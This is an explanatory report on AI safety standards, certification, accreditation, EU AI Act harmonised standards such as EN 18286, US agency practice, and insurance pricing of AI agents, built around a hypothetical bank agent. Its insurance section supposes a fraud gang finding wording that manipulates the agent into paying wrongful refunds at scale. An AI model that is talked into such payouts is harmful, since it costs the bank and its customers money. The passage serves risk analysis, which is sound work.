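# Open, peer-reviewed AI safety standards for regulators, certification bodies and insurers

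## Standards, certification and accreditation: what they are and who relies on them

A standard is a published document of requirements or methods that others agree or are required to follow. There are standards for water pipes, coffee pots, food safety and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Publishing a standard does not show that anyone follows it, so compliance is checked through conformity assessment, the general name for any procedure that shows that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. A certification is an independent third party's written statement of the result, and the organisation that issues it is a certification body. Accreditation is a higher body's formal confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial. Much of this vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), published for the whole field by the International Organization for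 Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work together on information technology.

The *ISO Survey 2025* from Global ACI, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates for management systems at the end of 2025. About half were for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. The survey included ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, for the first time that year.

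Suppose a bank puts an AI agent on its customer-service line to answer questions about accounts, block lost cards and refund small fees. The bank rents the underlying model from a developer, through a cloud provider, and adds its own instructions, documents and connections to its payment system. Some day the agent will give a customer wrong advice about a penalty, or refund money to a fraudster. The bank's regulator will want to know whether the bank took proper care, and its insurer will want to know how often such mistakes happen and what they cost. Neither has the time or access to examine the agent in detail, so both would rather rely on a check that someone else has already made.

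### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing assessed. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the thing. Examples are a developer's safety evaluations of its own model and the bank's trial calls to its own agent. An assessment is still first-party if a consultant does it on the provider's behalf and under its control. On this definition, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) working under the developer's direction is also a first party, even if an outside firm issues its report.

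A second party has a user's interest in what is being assessed, as the bank does when it examines the model developer before signing a contract. ISO/IEC also list regulators as second parties when they apply product laws on the public's behalf, which surprises people who think of regulators as neutral outsiders. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in what is being assessed. ISO/IEC do not list insurers as second parties, but an insurer that examines the agent before quoting has a financial stake in the result, so it is probably closer to a second party than to a third.

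Only a third party's statement counts as certification. The provider's own statement is called a declaration, and a second party's statement has no special name.

A declaration generally suits cases where failure does little harm, where penalties are effective, or where non-compliant products can be taken off the market, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American standards institute ANSI recommends considering third-party testing where the risks of non-compliance are high. A declaration could be enough for a bank's agent that recites branch opening hours. The choice is harder for an agent that moves money, because the bank can switch it off in a minute, which favours a declaration, but may never recover refunds the agent has already paid out.

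### The chain from requirement to accreditation

The requirements must first be written, then turned into a scheme, which is a set of rules specifying what assessors examine, which requirements they apply and what method they use. The scheme owner can be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body. Suppose a bankers' association owns a scheme for AI customer-service agents that includes a requirement on wrongful refunds.

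A laboratory then puts 2,000 scripted calls through the bank's agent, counts six wrongful refunds, and reports that number. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, testing produces information about whether something meets the requirements but does not include the statement that it does. The certification body makes that statement after reviewing the laboratory's report with the other evidence, and issues a certificate with a defined scope. Under most schemes it later repeats some of the checks, which is called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the agent no longer meets the requirements.

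Accreditation bodies examine certification bodies. In AI, for example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation that November. UKAS had set up a committee of experts to define good certification of AI management. It also sent assessors to watch certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS named seven certification bodies in its first group, with twelve more to follow.

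At each of these levels the assessor has a rulebook of its own.

| Rulebook | Who follows it | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory that runs the scripted calls |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | The firm that certifies the agent itself |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | The firm that certifies how the bank manages its AI |
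| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | UKAS, or its counterpart in another country |

These rulebooks cover the assessor's competence, impartiality and consistency. They were written for every trade, so an auditor could satisfy ISO/IEC 17021-1 without knowing anything about machine learning. ISO/IEC (2025) therefore added ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement to 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers conflicts of interest and the technical knowledge auditors need, but nearly half of its 31 pages are about calculating audit time. This matters because the easiest way for a certifier to undercut a rival is to spend fewer days on the audit. The standards are also being revised, and ISO/IEC 17065 reached its final draft in 2026, so a scheme should name the edition it relies on.

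Accreditation bodies are at the top of the chain, and formally they attest to their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011. Their peers in other countries back up this first-party statement by evaluating them. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), Global ACI took over the two older international arrangements on 1 January 2026. Its members recognise one another's accreditations, a principle UKAS calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere". BSI still has British, Dutch and, as BSI (2026) reported in March, American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, presumably because some customers prefer a mark they know.

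A certifier can also operate without accreditation. BSI warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. BSI sells accredited audits, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but a reader of any certificate should still look for the accreditation body's name.

This chain was not designed for the bank's difficulty, which is that several companies are involved in a single phone call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The certificate covers four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers reach models from various developers. If the bank's agent runs on Bedrock, the certificate applies to how AWS manages that service, but not to the bank's instructions or the agent's power to pay refunds. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence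 Certification* (2024), written by a group of academics and industry experts, found no well-developed map of who is responsible for what in such layered systems, or of whom an auditor should approach to verify a claim.

Regulators and insurers ultimately receive a certificate, but ISO/IEC are explicit that it gives no legal guarantee by itself, so any legal force has to come from the regulator. Two American agencies also supervise the bodies they rely on. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories only if they meet ISO/IEC 17025, ISO/IEC 17065 and OSHA's own policies, and then continues to audit them. The communications regulator requires its approved certifiers to take samples of certified radio equipment and report to it every year. In the European Union, a company can gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard,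 which is one written at the European Commission's request to support a law. The authorities then take the company to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

To price a policy, an insurer starts from the pure premium, the expected loss per policy, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. A certificate normally contains neither number. It helps the insurer only if certified agents turn out to cause fewer or smaller losses than uncertified ones, or if the underlying test results let the insurer estimate those losses.

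### What kind of certificate it is

Most AI certificates on the market concern management systems. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, what they record and what they do when something goes wrong. A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 is decent evidence that the bank has such arrangements and that an outside auditor has looked at them, but not that the agent gives correct answers. The think tank CEPA similarly notes that the certificates held by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that Claude cannot be misused or that Gemini is free from bias.

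ISO/IEC 42001 assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a given product performs, as Lagonsin (2026) correctly notes in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, a report on a maker of face-recognition door locks. Sellers do not always keep to this distinction. In *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI*, von Maltitz (2026), the chief executive of a South African company that sells AI voice agents, asks whether customers can trust the AI on the line and offers the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as the answer, and the bank could easily do the same.

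A product standard covers the properties or measured behaviour of the product itself, and can set performance or design requirements. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the maker choose the material, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave room for new designs. For the bank's agent, a ceiling on wrongful refunds would be a performance requirement, and human approval for every refund above £50 would be a design requirement. A product certificate is more useful than a management certificate to someone who cares about refunds, but only to the extent that its requirements cover them. The primer also gives the example of a coffee pot certified to a standard that covers the electrical safety of its cord but not the heating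 element. The certificate would be valid, but the pot might still start a fire. Similarly, an agent certified for polite language and data protection could still issue wrongful refunds if the standard had no requirement on payments.

Test methods are narrower still. A test method specifies how to measure something, such as how to script the 2,000 calls and what counts as a wrongful refund. A report that follows the method gives a result for a particular version of the agent under particular conditions. The method need not set a pass mark, because deciding whether six in 2,000 is good enough is a separate step.

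In a safety case, the company itself must make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The bank might claim that its agent cannot cause a large loss because the payment system blocks refunds above £50, staff review unusual patterns daily, and tests show few errors below the limit. A certificate on a safety case would mean that an independent assessor found the argument sound for that use. If the bank then lets the same agent advise on mortgages, the refund limit no longer addresses most of the danger, so the bank has to redo the argument.

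### Four meanings of "open"

People call a standard open in at least four senses, and a document can be open in one and closed in the rest.

It may be *free to read*. NIST gives its primer away, while ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006.

A standard may be *free to use*, which depends on copyright and patents. ISO/IEC forbid readers to copy their texts, or even post them on a company intranet, without written permission, and they warn that a standard may involve patented techniques. A document can easily be free to read but not free to use. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report on AI standards, has a licence that allows anyone to read and share it but bars commercial use.

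A standard may also be *open to participation*, so that outsiders can comment on drafts or join the committee. The German standards body DIN (2026) held a public enquiry on the draft of ISO/IEC 17065 until 28 October 2026 and sold the draft at prices from €124.80. *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), the listing for the draft from the Estonian standards body EVS, points readers to a commenting portal where they can view it.

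The last sense of "open" is *open about the evidence*, meaning that an outsider can see why a requirement is there, what supports the pass mark and what the assessors found. Certification bodies publish lists of the organisations they have certified and the scope of each certificate. The bank's insurer can learn from such a list that the certificate exists, but to price the risk it would also need to know about the six wrongful refunds and how the laboratory counted them.

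Open peer review belongs mostly to the last two senses. It means that qualified people outside the drafting group scrutinize a draft, and their comments and the replies are published. (The similar term "peer assessment" refers to assessment bodies checking one another, as the accreditation bodies do.) ISO instead uses committee consensus and voting. According to ISO (2025), a technical committee works on a draft until it reaches consensus. The draft then needs approval from at least 75% of the national standards bodies that cast a vote, and there is a further vote on the final text. The vote establishes that enough countries accept the document, which reviewers cannot do. But a delegation can vote yes because the text is harmless to its industry or because its members are tired of the process. A reviewer who thinks the ceiling on wrongful refunds is ten times too high has to give reasons,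 and the drafters have to answer them publicly. A standard that regulators and insurers are to rely on would therefore benefit from both procedures.

### Who writes AI standards

- **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the joint international committee on AI, and the source of ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006.
- **CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** writes the European standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, beginning with EN 18286 on quality management in July 2026.
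- **NIST** publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001.
- **IEEE**, the international engineers' society, publishes standards on the ethical design of systems.
- **Industry consortia** such as MLCommons, whose members include companies and universities, publish shared benchmarks for AI safety.
- **Insurers' own schemes** tie requirements to cover, as with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

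ISO does not certify anyone; private certification bodies do. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and report that firms do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. The Certification Working Group traced part of the confusion to the standards themselves, several of which set out careful procedures for making decisions about AI without settling whether the aim is safety, efficiency or profit. In its view, governments rather than standards bodies should make that choice.

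## What regulators require before they accept a standard

Since 1985, European legislators have written "essential requirements" into product law and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to the inquiry behind the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The AI Act of 2024 uses the same method for high-risk AI systems, which are those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers of these systems have duties including managing risks, keeping logs and allowing for human oversight. The Act leaves open how they do this, so the regulator has to decide whether a given standard meets the requirements well enough to deserve legal weight.

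The bank's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk if it only answers questions, blocks cards and refunds small fees. But the Act lists judging a customer's creditworthiness for a loan as a high-risk use. If the bank builds an agent that does this and runs it under its own name, the bank counts as the provider.

### From request to citation

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission names the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. It sent the first request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards organisations, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. An amended request replaced it in 2025. The first result from their committee JTC 21 was EN 18286, which supports Article 17 of the Act. That article requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system,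 meaning written policies and procedures for keeping its AI in line with the law.

Experts who join through their national standards bodies write the text. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, to explain the law and point out problems early. Seven had registered with JTC 21 when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the existing drafts. They found problems with the standards' technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Finding problems at this stage takes less work than finding them when a finished text comes up for approval, as often happened when the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards.

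The public enquiry comes next, and anyone can comment on the draft. The draft of EN 18286, labelled prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), went out on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including trade unions and consumer groups, could comment directly. The formal approval stage closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026). Under emergency measures from October 2025, however, a standard may skip the separate formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, according to Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July.

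At that point the standard still had no special legal effect. The Commission first had to review its substance and publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It did so three months later, on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. But in July BSI, which sells the British edition, was already describing it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which could easily have misled buyers. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said only that the citation was expected later in the year. Anyone who needs the legal effect should look for the reference in the Official Journal and note the edition, rather than rely on the seller's page.

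Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The ruling that made the Commission look harder

The Commission's review has carried more weight since 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard, once cited, forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The case began as a contract dispute. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt, and the building cracked because the stone contained pyrite, which swells. The dispute reached the Court because a harmonised standard covered the stone. One of the Court's reasons for its ruling was that the Commission subjects the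 drafting of such standards to "detailed monitoring" and checks the final text.

The Commission accepts both duties. It monitors JTC 21 through officials who attend its meetings and through reports that CEN and CENELEC must send every six months. It now cites standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation instead of among its notices. But it maintains that it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the text follows the law and the Commission's request. If the experts settle on a weak test for human oversight, the officials can warn them and later refuse to cite the standard, but they cannot write a better test. Refusal has serious drawbacks when the law's deadline is near and no other standard exists.

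### What a presumption of conformity is worth

Nobody has to follow a harmonised standard. If the bank uses its own method, it must persuade the authorities that the method satisfies the Act. If it follows a cited standard, the European Commission says the burden of proof shifts to "public authorities to disprove conformity".

An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only what is mapped there. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard to Article 17. The standard therefore helps the bank show that it has a proper procedure for testing its loan agent, but not that the agent is accurate (Article 15) or that the training data were representative (Article 10).

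Even for Article 17, the legal position is less clear than the announcements suggest. The 2024 text of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), grants high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which apply to the systems themselves. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the duties of providers. A recital in the European Commission's standardisation request likewise refers to a presumption for Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission asked for a quality-management standard and then cited it, so it evidently intends the citation to have some effect. A provider's lawyer should still read the annex and the current wording of Article 40 before promising the board a presumption for all of Article 17. BSI's phrase "conformity with the EU AI Act" is too broad even if the presumption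 does cover all of Article 17.

Under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, a financial institution that already complies with EU rules on internal governance is deemed to meet most of the quality-management duty. The remaining duties are mainly risk management, monitoring after release, and reporting serious incidents, so a bank may need much less of EN 18286 than a software start-up would.

A cited standard can also change who assesses a system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, assess their own conformity, so no certification body has to examine the loan agent. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may assess their own only if they have applied harmonised standards in full, and must otherwise go to a notified body. A vague standard would let these providers avoid outside scrutiny by following text that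 hardly constrains them, so the Commission has good reason to be strict about wording.

The presumption does not settle who pays for damage either. In *James Elliott*, the Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality under sales law. An insurer should therefore be cautious about assuming that following EN 18286 gives a bank a defence against a customer's claim.

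### The Commission's checklist

For its final review, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The standard must be coherent with EU legislation, and should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it inappropriately. Its wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests should be reproducible and suited to showing compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company's competence or resources.

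Take a clause for the loan agent: "The provider shall take appropriate measures to ensure that credit assessments are fair." It fails on wording and on testing, because two honest assessors could look at the same agent and disagree. A better clause might oblige the provider to take 1,000 past applications chosen by a stated method, change only the first name on each, run both versions, and report how often the decision changes. A second laboratory with the same files and the same version of the agent should get nearly the same number. (The clause still needs a limit on that number, and somebody has to justify the limit.)

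Only mandatory clauses can give a presumption of conformity. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by European Commission scientists, rules out documents that contain only guidance and recommendations. It also cautions against standards with a great many requirements, especially abstract ones, because they would burden providers without telling them what to do.

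Unlike the checklist, the brief also acknowledges that a standard for every high-risk system, from exam marking to border control, cannot set one accuracy threshold for them all. The scientists propose that the standard instead specify the criteria for choosing a metric and a threshold, and the evidence a provider needs to justify them. This is reasonable, but it shifts the arbitrary choice from the threshold to the assessment. If the bank may pick any threshold it can defend on paper, the assessor has to judge the quality of the defence, and assessors differ on that more than they do on a number. Standards for particular sectors or types of system could narrow the choice, but would mean more documents and more delay.

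Taken literally, the criterion about products should have ruled out EN 18286, the first standard the Commission cited, because a quality-management standard is almost entirely about the company. The simplest explanation is that the criterion was written for ordinary product law, whereas Article 17 places a duty on the company, and a standard has to follow the duty it supports. The Commission had already cited a quality-management standard under EU device law, EN ISO 13485 for medical device makers. The criterion still makes sense because it guards against drafters replacing tests of the product with requirements on the company. A drafter who cannot work out how to test a loan agent may be tempted to require that the testers hold a degree in statistics, and the Commission is right to refuse that as a test of the agent.

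EN 18286 was the easiest of the requested standards to base on existing practice, but it has the usual limit of a management-system standard. An auditor can verify that a bank has a procedure for reviewing complaints and that staff followed it in March. It is harder to verify that the procedure is adequate, and no laboratory can rerun it.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and found it unsuitable as the quality-management standard, even though certifiers were already selling audits against it and European standards bodies can adopt an international standard whole. The Commission concluded that the two documents use different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different overall objectives.

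Like other management-system standards, ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, in practice on the organisation's goals. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people. The Joint Research Centre regards this as a fundamental difference between the existing international work and what the Act needs.

Suppose the loan agent wrongly rejects one in fifty creditworthy applicants, mostly people with irregular incomes. The bank loses a little interest on each, few applicants complain, and the loan book looks healthy. A manager who weighs risks to the bank's objectives could reasonably accept this and record why. Under the Act, the loss to the rejected applicants counts however little it costs the bank.

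ISO/IEC 42001 was rejected even though it requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects individuals and society. The standard largely leaves the organisation to decide how to act on that assessment, and lets it choose controls to suit its own objectives. A bank could run an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 system in a country with no AI law, whereas Article 17 has the narrower purpose of keeping the provider in compliance with the Act.

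The certificates are still useful. The Commission agrees that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up an AI management system, and much of a certified bank's existing system should carry over to EN 18286. Purchasers can also use the certificate to screen suppliers. But under European law, the bank still has to redo the risk assessment from the applicant's side, and the older certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

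### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act's duties for the high-risk uses it lists, such as credit scoring, were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission did not cite EN 18286 until ten weeks later. If the law had not been amended, every provider would have been under the duties for those ten weeks with no cited standard to follow. The Joint Research Centre had noticed the problem in 2024, when it reported that reaching agreement on new work items was straining the committees' decision-making.

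In July 2026, legislators delayed the duties for the listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside already regulated products, such as machinery, by a year, to 2 August 2028. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment in full. In a recital to the text, the Council of the EU (2026) gave the delayed preparation of standards as one of the reasons.

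Companies that the law will regulate send experts to the committees that write the standards, and the committees' delays have given those companies extra time to comply. Even if nobody stalled on purpose, the companies now have an incentive to stall next time. Legislators could reduce that incentive by deciding in advance what will apply if the standards are late.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, provided that no suitable standard is cited or expected soon. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps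 issue guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. Its caution is understandable, since it would need the same scarce experts, but the power puts little pressure on a slow committee if nobody prepares to use it.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which Parliament and Council have yet to agree. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications may be used, and let interim documents support conformity while the full standard is unfinished. The Commission expects to cut the average development time from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the first request to citation, which was faster than average but slower than the AI Act's timetable required. For anyone writing an open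 standard outside the official bodies, the most interesting part of the proposal is greater use of external technical specifications, under conditions and safeguards, which might one day give such a standard a way into EU law that does not start in JTC 21.

Most of the requested standards have still to arrive. The most important is probably the one on risk management, prEN 18228, because several others depend on it. A provider is supposed to choose its data checks, for example, in the light of the risks it has found. The Joint Research Centre set out what each standard should contain:

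| Area | Article | What the standard should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Ways to find and reduce risks to people, with tests showing that the measures work |
| Data | 10 | Methods for measuring bias, representativeness, correctness and completeness |
| Record keeping | 12 | A minimum set of logged items, and rules for planning and testing the logs |
| Transparency | 13 | The information a user organisation needs, including known limitations |
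| Human oversight | 14 | How to choose oversight measures and test them, with real people where needed |
| Accuracy | 15 | Criteria for choosing and justifying metrics and thresholds |
| Robustness | 15 | Test conditions that include errors, faults and inconsistent surroundings |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Technical and organisational measures, partly from existing security standards |

The Commission's list also includes a tenth standard, on conformity assessment. Until these standards are cited, the bank can gain a presumption of conformity only for its paperwork and must argue the rest of its case article by article.

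### How American agencies decide

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's standardization request or Official Journal citation. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells federal agencies to use standards from private bodies where they can, and Circular A-119 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget explains how. An agency that needs a technical rule should prefer a voluntary consensus standard to writing its own, unless that would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical. If it writes its own, it must report why.

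The circular, last revised in 2016, defines a voluntary consensus standard by the process used to develop it. Participation must be open to interested parties, and no single interest may dominate. The standards body must provide due process, including adequate notice and time to review drafts, and it must offer an appeal. Consensus means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, after the body has considered objections fairly. An agency must also judge whether the standard suits its purpose. The circular favours performance requirements over design requirements where feasible.

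Open peer review alone would not satisfy this definition. Suppose five academics write a standard for loan agents, publish it, and answer every comment in public. They still decide everything, and a lender who thinks they have ignored a serious objection cannot appeal. The circular allows an agency to use a standard from outside the consensus system, but it gives preference to consensus standards. The academics could qualify for that preference by adding a balanced decision-making group and an appeals procedure.

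Agencies often adopt a standard by reference, which means naming the document in a regulation. Federal rules limit the reference to the edition the agency approved, and a later edition has no force until the agency amends the regulation. This delay is tolerable for steel pipe, but AI systems may change several times between editions, so an agency could end up enforcing a test that every model now passes easily.

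The Food and Drug Administration is more flexible about medical devices. It keeps a public database of recognised standards, and a manufacturer may declare conformity with one of them instead of submitting some of the underlying test data. The agency can recognise all or part of a standard, specifying which parts, and can withdraw recognition. It still decides whether the device may go on sale. Since a 2016 law, anyone may ask it to recognise a standard from a nationally or internationally recognised body, and it must answer within 60 days and publish its reasons. In Europe, a drafter whom the Commission has not invited has no such right to an answer.

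### Tests a drafter can apply

A drafter who hopes for legal weight on either side of the Atlantic can try these before anyone else reads the text:

1. Write beside each requirement the article of law it supports. Move anything without an article to an annex, and list the articles that no requirement covers, so that nobody sells the standard as covering the whole law.
2. Delete every sentence with "should" in it and read what is left. Only the mandatory part can support a presumption, and it has to make sense alone.
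3. Give two assessors the same evidence and keep them apart. Rewrite any clause on which they reach different verdicts.
4. Look up the definition of risk and ask who gets hurt. If a harm to a loan applicant counts only when it costs the bank money, the standard has the same defect as ISO/IEC 42001 had for Article 17.
5. For each requirement on staff, skills or procedures, find the legal duty that falls on the company. If there is none, replace the requirement with a property of the system that a laboratory can measure.
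6. Keep the comments, the replies, the list of who decided and the outcome of any appeal. An American agency will want to see them, and they are very hard to reconstruct afterwards.
7. Compare the delivery date with the date on which the law starts to apply. If the whole standard will be late, finish the requirements that the other parts depend on first.

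## What insurers need from a standard

An agent that complies with every law will still make expensive mistakes, and an insurer has to price them in advance. The insurer's underwriter decides whether to cover the bank, at what price and on what terms. A standard helps the underwriter if it requires the bank to produce evidence of how often the agent fails and how much a failure can cost.

### From a failure to a price

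The underwriter starts with loss scenarios, the ways the agent could cause losses the policy covers. The agent might refund a fee the customer owed, or give thousands of customers the same wrong advice about a penalty. A fraudster might find wording that makes it pay out every time. The underwriter estimates the frequency and severity of each scenario, multiplies them, and adds up the results to get the pure premium.

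Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, adapt this method to AI agents. The lead author and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. The co-authors also include insurers, academics and staff of AI developers. They propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

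Probability here means the chance of a failure per unit of use. Exposure is the amount of use, ideally measured in calls or transactions rather than the company's revenue. The next two factors adjust for the agent's design and its industry. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that many policyholders claim at once.

In the laboratory's test, the bank's agent paid six wrongful refunds in 2,000 scripted calls, or 0.3%. If customers ask for 20,000 refunds a year and the average wrongful refund is £30, these everyday errors cost 60 × £30 = £1,800 a year. No bank needs insurance for a loss that small, so the insurer would leave it to the bank through a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays.

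Fraud is a bigger worry. Suppose a gang finds wording that gets refunds approved and automates 40,000 calls over a weekend, each for the maximum refund of £50. The bank loses £2 million. If the underwriter puts the chance of this at one in a hundred per year, the risk adds £20,000 to the pure premium, eleven times the cost of the everyday errors. The scripted calls give almost no information about the chance of such an attack.

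A standard can still reduce the severity. Suppose it requires an hourly cap on refunds, the bank sets the cap at 100 across all customers, and staff notice the attack within a day. The gang then gets at most 2,400 refunds of £50, or £120,000. A laboratory can check in an afternoon that the cap works, so the underwriter can give credit for it without waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest using red teaming to estimate the upper end of severity, and tests under normal working conditions to estimate frequency.

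### Why benchmark scores and governance policies are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions, safeguards and documents.

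Several things also have to happen before a wrong answer leads to a claim. If a model gets 5% of benchmark questions wrong, the underwriter still needs to know how often the bank's customers ask similar questions, how often staff catch the error, how often the customer loses money, and how often the bank has to pay. Even a test designed for the bank leaves a lot of uncertainty. If it finds six failures in 2,000 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 0.1% to 0.65%.

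A governance policy describes what staff are supposed to do, and insurers usually learn about it from a questionnaire, which policyholders often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters who responded to one thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in the other had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different firms, so the comparison is rough. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit makes false answers less likely, but it doesn't give the underwriter an estimate of how often losses will occur or how large they will be.

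More useful evidence is available. In AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, the company lists things a financial institution could measure. They include the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, the time needed to detect and reverse an error, and the number of institutions that use the same model. A standard could turn such measures into requirements:

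| What the underwriter estimates | What a standard could require from the bank |
|---|---|
| Loss scenarios | A list of every action the agent can take and every system it can reach |
| Frequency | Failures and trials for each type of task, with the test conditions and the agent's version |
| Severity | Tested caps on payments, and a measured time to stop the agent |
| Exposure | Monthly counts of calls and payments |
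| Correlation | The model, cloud provider and payment tools it depends on, and any backups |
| Cause of a loss | Logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did |

### How long it takes to see a difference

Eventually an insurer will want to know whether certified firms cost less to insure. Suppose uncertified firms make claims at a rate of 2% a year, and the average claim is $500,000. Their pure premium is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000. If certified firms claim at 1.4%, theirs is $7,000. If the insurer adds 20% for correlated losses and sets aside a fifth of the final premium for expenses and profit, it charges uncertified firms $15,000 and certified firms $10,500.

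But a gap of 0.6 percentage points could easily be luck. The number of policy-years the insurer needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two claim rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With 0.02 and 0.014, n is about 7,300. An insurer with 500 certified and 500 uncertified clients would need more than fourteen years.

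This calculation only counts claims, but the premium also depends on their size. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice their average, the insurer needs about 37,000 policy-years in each group to detect the $3,000 difference in average cost. If certification had a larger effect and cut the claim rate from 2% to 1%, the insurer could detect the lower rate with about 2,300 policy-years in each group.

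In a young market, a discount for certification mostly reflects the underwriter's judgement, and a seller who says that claims data already prove a modest benefit should be asked how many policy-years of data support this. Insurers could gather enough data sooner by pooling their records. Ten insurers of the size above could reach 7,300 policy-years in about a year and a half if they all defined "certified" and "claim" the same way. According to Trout and colleagues, American law already lets insurers pool claims data, and the main obstacle is that each insurer hopes to profit from its own.

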